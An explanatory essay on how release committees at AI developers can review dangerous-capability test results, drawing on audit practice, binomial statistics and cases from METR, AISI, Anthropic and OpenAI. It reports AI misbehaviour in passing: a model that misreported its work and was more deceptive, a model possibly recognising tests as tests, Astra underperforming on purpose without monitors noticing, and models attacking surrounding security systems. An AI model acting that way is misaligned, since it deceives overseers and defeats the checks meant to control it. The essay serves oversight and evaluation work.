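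The review went back to the five people whose answers went against the expected conclusion, but not to the eleven whose answers supported it. This tends to happen when a review sets out to explain differences. METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees, though it had only summaries of the conversations. A reviewer trying to overturn the conclusion would also have asked some of the eleven how much they had used the model and why they were sure.

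Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, because it assumed AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR's other significant objection was that AI could dramatically speed up AI research before fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, Anthropic could correctly answer "not fully automated" and still miss the danger.

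In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of harmful autonomous actions by two earlier models was very low but not negligible (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the same claim about Opus 4.6, but this time had two major disagreements with how Anthropic supported it. The reviewers thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests of its behaviour as tests, and they found little convincing evidence of the upper limit of its abilities. They did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch abilities of concern as they emerged, which is very close to what an auditor means by a lack of precision.

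The reviewers also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and learned from the answers that an automated scan of the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Anthropic had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also told them that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse in them than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability those experiments tested, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

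In both of these 2026 reviews, METR agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks or months without a major incident. A committee that signs off before release doesn't have that evidence, so it needs better test results than METR did to reach the same confidence.

### Can the reviewer say no?

METR could find faults but had no power over the release. Opus 4.6 was already on the market, and a confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of METR's review. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and METR wants to limit such pre-publication checks in future to removing sensitive information.

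A reviewer needs authority and competence in the subject under review. In the invented case, someone on the committee must be able to read the record of a network attack and see whether it succeeded. Because it lacked the expertise, METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's report or look deeply into whether AI research is a good early proxy for other fields. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, the newest member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, previously evaluated advanced models for the US government, including abilities that affect national security.

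Reviewers need the authority to order more testing as well as to vote at the end. Suppose the invented committee finds one mis-scored success. The corrected result is 2 in 20, still below the threshold, but the committee no longer trusts the scoring and wants 100 new attempts. If only the head of product can order them and the launch is in two days, the committee can only sign or complain. By the auditors' standard, the review would fail on design, however skilled its members, because they lack the necessary authority.

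In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the company's August Risk Report but had not done so, and urges the Trust to ask next time.

After reviewing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch that October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reports its work to users. In tests it had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes misreported what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said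 it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original press report did not name. It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less readily on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

Someone at OpenAI stopped a release shortly before it was due, a day before the company's annual developer conference. This is good evidence that the authority to stop a release existed, and it rules out the worst possibility, a process that approves everything.

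OpenAI's decision to scrap the release is much weaker evidence about precision. Review controls are meant to catch results that look good but are wrong, and here the tests gave bad results that the people in charge believed. The results also concerned the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have caught a false finding that a model was below the threshold. The decision followed months of scrutiny over the Hugging Face breach, and the same results might not have stopped a release under less scrutiny. Jain's "extremely high bar", as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, applied to models that OpenAI ships to users, so the decision doesn't show how strictly the company judges models for its own use.

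### Would fault-finding make reviews slow and hostile?

A developer might object that a committee looking for faults would hold up every release and set colleagues against each other. Such a review can cause delay. METR began its review of the automated research section on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final versions on 27 April, more than seven weeks later. Few developers would wait that long before each release.

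But METR was reviewing a long written argument from outside, by correspondence. The invented committee has 19 failed attempts to read, which would take less than ten hours at half an hour each. Getting a list of every run takes minutes if the team's software keeps one. A real release involves many more tests, so the committee would have to start with those where a plausible error would change the determination. It could save more time by asking for the records when testing begins instead of on the day of the meeting.

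The exchanges with METR don't look hostile. METR and Anthropic staff shared a chat channel, METR sent its list of disagreements a month before the final version, and some of Anthropic's answers led METR to drop or downgrade objections. The reviewers looked for faults, found several and still agreed with the conclusions. Auditors call this attitude professional skepticism, and PCAOB staff ask for it when auditors evaluate weaknesses in a company's controls.

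The objection has some force in two places. First, a team that expects a hunt for mistakes may write less down, so the developer would have to treat an incomplete record as a fault in itself. Second, if the committee re-checks only the failures, it will bias the results, because re-checking can then only raise the success rate. Over many tests, this will push some determinations to a false "above". In the invented case that is tolerable, because the result would be a limit on which customers get some abilities. Where the policy calls for a long halt, the committee should look just as hard for successes that weren't real.

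## What should the reviewer expect before seeing the results?

A committee looking for errors needs some idea of what the results should be so that it can decide which ones deserve a closer look. The wholesaler's finance manager has a sales forecast, but a release committee has to make its own forecast of the results.

### Why a plausible figure is not enough

Without a forecast, the finance manager would take $4.6 million of sales in June for a good month, and would notice little besides an extreme figure like $40 million. The committee in the invented case would be worse off, because a difficult network attack could plausibly succeed never, once or ten times in 20 attempts. Asking only whether 1 in 20 could be right would not help the committee, because most wrong figures could seem right too.

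A reviewer can't rely on the testing team's draft for an expected result, because the team wrote the draft after seeing the results. Suppose the team reports a 5 percent success rate and says it expected a low rate because the network is well defended. If faulty scoring produced that figure, the team's explanation was built around an error, and comparing the result with the explanation won't expose it. A reviewer who reads "5 percent" before asking herself what she would have predicted will probably settle on a number close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. She can avoid this by writing down a range and her reasons, with the date, before testing starts.

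Her sources also have to be free of the faults she is looking for. If the same faulty software scored the previous model's attempts, that result would also be too low, and the two results would match even though both were wrong.

### The previous model's result

In the invented case, suppose again that the previous model, which the developer released 182 days earlier, succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts at the same attack. This result is the closest comparison for the figure under review, because both tests use the same network and marked file. But with only 20 attempts, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 38 percent, so the older model may have been much weaker or much stronger than this result suggests.

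The test may have changed between the two models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, revised 53 existing tasks and moved to different testing software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55 percent, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, though neither model had changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to random noise.

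Sometimes there is no earlier result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model late or skip it. A developer can avoid this gap in its own tests by keeping the old model and running the current version of the test on it.

An earlier model's result can be correct and still be a very bad guide to how a new model will do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. A reviewer who expected GPT-6 Astra to do about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol would have predicted a success rate near 0% instead of 100%.

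### Capability trends

A reviewer can allow for progress by extending a trend, but she has to choose which one. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the time horizon, each for a different period. The table extends them over the 182 days between the invented developer's two models. The starting horizon of 320 minutes is METR's January estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The last column uses an invented rule that a model's odds of completing a given task double whenever its horizon doubles. Odds of 3 successes to 17 failures, multiplied by 1.9, become 5.7 to 17, or about 5 successes in 20.

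| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in 182 days | 320 minutes becomes | 3 in 20 becomes (invented rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 times | 10 hours | 5 in 20 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 14 hours | 6 in 20 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 times | 22 hours | 8 in 20 |

All three trends put the new model above the threshold of 4 in 20, but their estimates of how much it has improved differ by more than a factor of two.

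The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that time, the slowest trend leads to a horizon of about 7 hours and the fastest to just under 10. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is higher than any of the trends, but the interval contains them all, so the result did not settle which trend was right.

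The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. A release reviewer has to predict a success rate on one test, which depends on the level, so she needs the less certain of the two estimates. The highest and lowest horizons are about 2.4 doublings apart, or seven months of progress on METR's fastest trend.

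AISI's own estimates are more directly relevant to a network attack. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that models complete 80 percent of the time. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The February estimate seemed solid, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

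AISI had never offered its fitted curve as a forecast, and in May it could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It was also running out of tasks hard enough to settle the question. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The version of a model also matters, because a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts that no model had completed before.

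The readings since October don't narrow the range the reviewer should expect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

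Part of that acceleration shows only in unreleased models. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, which METR said was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet launched. A committee inside a developer can use such data, which gives it an advantage over anyone limited to public results.

A narrower disagreement concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. Over six months, the two rates differ by about one point. But the reviewer cannot tell from either rate how many points on the index correspond to one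 more successful network attack.

### Compute, human baselines and related tests

A reviewer can know a model's training compute, the amount of computing power used to train it, before any test begins, but it is the least precise of the sources for predicting results. According to Infobae, METR was sure that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to the company's use of AI in its own research. A reviewer who based her expectation on compute alone would have missed the acceleration.

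OpenAI has proposed comparing models by their perplexity at the end of the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. GPT-5.2 could do much more than GPT-4, so similar perplexity is no reason to expect similar results on a test of dangerous abilities.

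Human baselines show how hard a task is. If an expert needs 14 hours for the simulated attack, the reviewer can compare that with the new model's estimated horizon. But the expert's time is often an estimate too. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks, and notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

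Related tests can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's AI agents completed, on their own, 79 percent of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An outsider might have expected similar rates, since these are all jobs in the same company. Likewise, a model may be good at finding software flaws but poor at moving through a network without getting stuck, or the reverse.

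What the reviewer should expect also depends on the type of test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the main finding that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Results on the invented test are easier to predict because software can check whether the model copied the marked file. A reviewer who applied the exponential trend to a test of experimental planning would probably expect too much.

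### Forecasts written before the test

People can combine this evidence in a written forecast and later check how accurate it was. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave her somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

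AISI predicted more firmly that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI said in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), "It was solved the first time we used it". The people who made this prediction had built the test and measured progress in the field for years.

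In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

These forecasters all expected too little, but others have expected too much. The researchers who ran the trial of novices in a biology laboratory planned for success rates several times higher than they observed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is widening. His criticism matters less for the invented reviewer, who has to predict a test result, not how useful the model will be in an office.

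For a release sign-off, overestimating the results is safer than underestimating them. If the reviewer's expected range is too high, a correct low result will look suspicious, and the committee will spend some hours checking records that are in order. If the range is too low, a false "below" will look normal. Recent forecasts of benchmark results have mostly been too low, so a reviewer who is unsure which trend to use should take the top of her range from the fastest one.

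### Three to six expected, one reported

Before testing began, the hypothetical committee member wrote "3 to 6 successes in 20". She chose 3 because a new model should do at least as well as its predecessor, and 6 because that is where the middle trend leads. The team later reported 1 success in 20.

This figure looks reassuring without the note, but with it the committee has to explain why a newer model did worse than the older one at something models have been rapidly improving at. It could be bad luck. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent, the bottom of her range, would succeed at most once in 20 attempts about 18 percent of the time, but at 30 percent, the top of her range, that falls to less than 1 percent. The new model may also actually be weaker at network attacks, perhaps because the developer trained it mainly for something else.

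A broken set-up is the first thing to rule out, because it is common and easy to check. If the team built a route through the network into the test, it can write a script that follows the route and copies the file. If the script fails, the model never had a fair chance. This check isn't available for every test. AISI deliberately planted no route in Zero Energy, so there was no known solution to replay.

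Another check is to rerun the previous model in the current set-up. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, about a third. METR took this as evidence that some models are sensitive to the prompts and tools around them, though the difference almost disappeared on the new set of tasks. If the invented developer's older model also does much worse than it did six months earlier, the committee should suspect the set-up before concluding that the new model is weak.

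Weak elicitation leaves evidence in the records of the 19 failures. The model may have refused to attack because the team forgot to switch off its safeguards, or it may have reached its limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In its trend measurements, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that more would probably still help. If most of the 19 failures ended at the token limit, the 5 percent result mainly reflects that limit.

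An unexpectedly high result also needs explaining, though it is less dangerous in a release decision than an unexpectedly low one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fault in Zero Energy's router that let the models disguise their connections as internal and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. AISI's prediction was badly wrong, but the models also solved a somewhat easier test than the one AISI had made the prediction about.

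### Where the comparison is too loose

The note helped catch a surprising result in this case, but this check would miss many errors that matter. Suppose the model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30 percent, and the scoring software missed three of those successes. The team would report 3 in 20, which is inside the expected range and below the threshold, so comparing the result with the note would not reveal the problem. If the model had succeeded in 4 attempts, a single missed success would lead to the same report.

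The reviewer could not fix this by narrowing her range. Even if she knew that the model's true success rate was exactly 25 percent, chance alone would spread the results of 20 attempts from about 2 to 9 successes, which includes the threshold of 4. As long as a realistic range spans the threshold, the comparison can show that a figure is odd but can't confirm that a model is "below". The PCAOB staff's warning about comparing unpredictable accounts with forecasts applies even more strongly here, because accountants at least have a budget and last year's figures in the same currency to compare against.

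The reviewer can rely more on comparison with earlier models when the whole expected range is far from the threshold and there is a specific reason to expect that range. If a large model never succeeded in 100 attempts and the developer wants to release a much smaller model trained on similar data, it is sensible to expect 0 or 1 successes in 20 attempts, and a result that matches needs little further work. This reasoning doesn't apply to a new flagship model, however badly its predecessor did, as the move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra showed.

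For most releases near a threshold, a finding of "below" therefore has to rest on checks that do not depend on anyone's forecast. The committee compares the reported attempts with the system's own list of runs, reads the failed attempts for mis-scored successes, has someone replay a known solution, and asks a person outside the testing team to try again with better tools and a larger allowance. The forecast helps the committee decide where to start. A new test has no earlier results to base a forecast on, so the committee should do all of these checks whatever the reported figure is.

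## How close to the limit must a result be before someone investigates?

Before results arrive, a committee needs a rule for which ones to question. The PCAOB staff consider an investigation threshold near the size of a material error less precise than a lower one. In the invented sign-off, the limit is 20 percent, or 4 successes in 20 attempts, so a committee that investigated only reports of 4 or more successes would be setting its threshold too high.

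How bad a mistake can get past a review depends on luck. The wholesaler's finance manager missed a doubled order because June happened to be a poor month. A model at the limit can also do poorly in a run of 20 attempts, and in this case we can calculate how often that happens.

### Luck in 20 attempts

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible number of successes in a series of attempts, if every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects another. For n attempts with a true success rate p, the chance of exactly k successes is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ multiplied by the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed.

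A model whose true success rate is exactly at the 20 percent limit fails any one attempt 80 percent of the time, so it fails all 20 with a probability of 0.8²⁰, about 1.2 percent. The probability of exactly one success is 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, about 5.8 percent, because the success can fall on any of the 20 attempts. The same method gives 13.7 percent for two successes and 20.5 percent for three. Such a model therefore scores 3 or fewer about 41 percent of the time, and a committee that investigates only scores of 4 or more will catch it about 59 percent of the time.

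A lower threshold catches more of these models but also makes the committee investigate models that are well below the limit. The table shows how often each rule leads to an investigation at different true rates.

| Investigate at | True rate 20% | True rate 10% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more successes | 59% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 3 or more | 79% | 32% | 7.5% |
| 2 or more | 93% | 61% | 26% |
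| 1 or more | 99% | 88% | 64% |

Lowering the threshold for investigation from 4 to 2 cuts the chance of missing a model at the limit from 41 percent to 7 percent. But the committee then investigates about a quarter of the models whose true rate is only 5 percent.

The hypothetical team reported 1 success, which would not trigger an investigation even under the rule of 2 or more. The committee member who had written down an expected range of 3 to 6 would still have questioned the result because it was surprisingly low. Without such a forecast, the committee would have to ask how much a single success proves.

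### What one success in 20 rules out

A test with 1 success in 20 attempts has a reported rate of 5 percent, but it does not rule out a true rate at the 20 percent limit. One way to check this is to calculate the one-sided 95 percent upper bound. This is the highest true rate that would produce a result this low at least 5 percent of the time, which is the conventional cutoff for a plausible result. Here the bound is about 21.6 percent, which is above the limit.

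The result comes close to passing. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent would score 0 or 1 in 20 attempts about 6.9 percent of the time, which is not sharply different from the 5 percent cutoff. One success in 22 attempts would have passed, as would none in 20, which gives an upper bound of about 14 percent. Still, the team wrote "below the threshold" based on a result that a model at the threshold would produce in about one of every 14 tests, and a reader who saw only the score of 5 percent would not know that.

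More attempts help a great deal. The team could rule out a 20 percent success rate with up to 5 successes in 50 attempts, or up to 13 in 100. A model whose true rate is 5 percent would meet the 50-attempt standard about 96 percent of the time. With 20 attempts, it would need zero successes, which would happen only 36 percent of the time. A committee that applied the standard honestly to a 20-attempt test would therefore leave most harmless models under suspicion.

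It therefore seems better to investigate any result whose upper bound reaches the capability threshold than to use a fixed count. This rule adjusts to the number of attempts and gives the testing team a reason to run more.

### Ten attempts at a corporate network

The same arithmetic applies to real tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

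AISI published the counts, and the binomial distribution supplies the ranges around them. For 3 of 10, the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. For 6 of 10, it runs from about 26 to 88 percent. (These intervals are two-sided: they leave out the most extreme 2.5 percent at each end.)

The two intervals overlap heavily. If the checkpoints were equally able and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37 percent of the time, so the two counts are weak evidence that the model improved. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, which no earlier model had done, and this is stronger evidence.

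AISI was not deciding whether to release anything, but suppose a developer had applied the hypothetical 20 percent limit to these results. Six successes in 10 would be enough to conclude that a model was above the limit, since a model with a 20 percent success rate does that well less than 1 percent of the time. Three in 10 would not be enough, because the same model gets 3 or more about 32 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, had never finished in about 10 attempts, but a committee could not have declared it below the limit, because zero in 10 gives an upper bound of about 26 percent on the success rate.

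AISI also reported how far each attempt got. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. A reviewer who saw only Opus 4.6's zero completions would miss that it was getting halfway on average. A committee could sensibly investigate a model that never finishes but often reaches the last few steps. But it couldn't treat ten attempts at 32 steps as 320 attempts, because a model that gets stuck at step 12 never tries the next 20.

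These intervals account only for chance. AISI's token cap probably made Mythos Preview look weaker than it is. AISI's simulated networks make the model look stronger than it would be against real targets, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

### How much uncertainty do testers report?

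In its work on the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, AISI shows a band of uncertainty around each model's result. It produces the band by bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets at random from its existing tasks and runs, repeating the calculation 1,000 times, and plotting how much the results vary. The band reflects chance in both the choice of tasks and the outcome of each run. The bands for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview extend very far upwards because the test had no tasks hard enough to show how good those models were.

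For its network simulations, AISI gives counts and the range between the best and worst runs, which lets a reader calculate the rest. A percentage alone does not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The text does not give the number of tests, so a reader cannot tell how high GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be. As a rough guide, zero in n attempts rules out rates above 3/n, so the rate could still be as high as 10 percent after zero in 30 attempts, or 1 percent after zero in 300.

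Developers have no common standard to follow. Among other open problems, Ziosi and colleagues identify how much risk is acceptable and how to set the criteria for it. The 5 percent convention comes from ordinary statistics, and nobody has shown that it is the right allowance for a model that could help someone attack a hospital. A committee that adopted 1 percent instead would need stronger evidence to say "below". Zero in 20 would narrowly fall short, because a model at 20 percent scores zero about 1.2 percent of the time.

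### Margins below the threshold

Running more attempts does not correct faults in the test. Suppose the scoring software misses half of all successes, so a model with a true success rate of 20 percent appears to have a rate of 10 percent. If the team runs 100 attempts and accepts 13 or fewer reported successes as proof that the model is below the limit, it will wrongly clear this model about 88 percent of the time. With the original 20 attempts, the chance of a report of 0 or 1 was 39 percent. The larger test is much worse here because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

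One protection is a warning level set well below the real limit. If the committee believes that scoring faults and weak elicitation together could hide up to half of a model's successes, it should ask the team to rule out a success rate of 10 percent instead of 20. In 100 attempts, that means 4 successes or fewer. However, a model with a true success rate of 5 percent would fail this test about 56 percent of the time. For such a model to pass reliably, the team would have to run several hundred attempts, or find and fix the faults so that the committee could raise the warning level.

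Anthropic's former policy used a different kind of margin, based on how much a model might have grown since its last thorough test. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the company's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would routinely check whether six months had passed since the last comprehensive assessment, or whether effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown more than fourfold. Either would trigger a new comprehensive assessment. The critic who started the discussion objected that "routinely" was too loose and wanted a fixed interval of at most six months.

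An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied to the critic that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. This is a reasonable argument, and it is how a margin is supposed to work. But once models get close to a threshold, weak elicitation that made no difference before can change the determination, and the test results may look no different.

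A margin measured in compute or months also assumes that abilities grow smoothly. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A modest margin would not have covered a jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved AISI's Zero Energy network, to GPT-6 Astra, which always did.

Under version 2.2 of the older policy, from May 2025, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels if it could not immediately put the required third-level protections in place for a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reorganised the scheme around a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and external review, and Version 3.4 (2026) keeps that structure. GovAI finds the roadmap and reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.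 An outsider could at least check whether six months had passed, but judging whether the argument in a Risk Report leaves enough room for error takes much more information.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI acted on test results for GPT-6 Astra before it was sure of them. Its internal tests in early August 2026 pointed to large advances in hacking ability. On the night of 6 August, based on those tests and experts' assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it said so publicly the next day.

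Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

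The wording of the question changes where the burden of proof falls. When the evidence is thin, a committee will answer no to both "is this model above the threshold?" and "can we rule out that it is above?", but a no to the second question means more precautions. In the invented result, one success in 20 gives a best estimate of 5 percent, so the model is probably below the threshold. But the upper bound is 21.6 percent, so the committee can't rule out that it is above.

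OpenAI acted on the warning alone. It imposed the pauses and close monitoring that made the August determination burdensome, and said it would bring in government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. By then OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

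A better test settled the question. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

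Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the designation when the release began two days later. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted customers, whose predecessor it had rated High.

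Twenty items were enough here because one working attack on a hardened browser proves that the model can build one, whatever its success rate. Twenty failures would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't. A browser and an operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's post does not explain how it interpreted the word. But the company resolved that doubt cautiously, as it should at that level. All of this is OpenAI's own account, and the case can't show how often the company would notice a model whose tests made it look weaker than it was.

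Statistics cannot solve that last problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in adversarial tests, the model could underperform without its monitors noticing. The company found no sign that Astra tends to do this unprompted, and its other tests suggest that the model respects restrictions better than its predecessor. Still, every bound in this section applies only to the performance a model showed in the test.

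### What an investigation has to contain

An auditor testing a review wants evidence of how the reviewer investigated each difference. The following steps would let the hypothetical committee provide that evidence, though no standard prescribes them for AI developers.

The committee needs to write down its triggers before testing, so that nobody can argue on the day about whether 5 percent is worrying. Here, it investigates if either the upper bound reaches the limit or the result falls outside the range a member predicted.

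The committee next lists possible causes of the figure, such as faulty scoring, missing runs or weak elicitation, and writes down what it would expect to see if each were true. If the cause was bad luck, a fresh set of attempts should score higher with nothing changed, but if the model is weak, it should not. Without this list, investigators tend to stop at the first explanation that sounds right.

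The team should check that the scorer works before running the test again. Otherwise, it may spend a week measuring the output of a broken scorer. The committee should also decide in advance how many attempts to allow and which results would clear the model.

The investigation has to end with one of three findings: the model is below the limit, it is at or above the limit, or the committee still can't tell. In the last case, the safeguards should apply as if the model were above the limit, since otherwise a team could get its model released by running out of time.

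Reviewers who correct a wrong number also need to find out why it got through. The PCAOB staff describe an audit in which a valuation specialist found that some of a company's recorded asset values were outside a reasonable range. The company corrected them, but the auditors never asked why the company's own controls had let unsupported assumptions through, and the staff counted that as a failure. If the invented committee finds three mis-scored successes, it should correct the result to 4 in 20 and then check every other test that used the same scoring software.

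Finally, the record must include every run, the reasons for discarding any, the trigger, the explanations considered and the name of whoever decided. Someone needs all of this to repeat the committee's analysis, as the auditor of the four branches repeated the controllers' analysis.

### Running the test again until it passes

A second test is often justified, which makes it easy to abuse. Suppose the committee investigates only results of 4 or more out of 20 attempts, and the model's true rate is 20 percent. Whenever the result is too high, the team reruns all 20 attempts, each time with a plausible reason such as a slow server. The model has a 41 percent chance of passing the first time and an 80 percent chance of passing within three tries.

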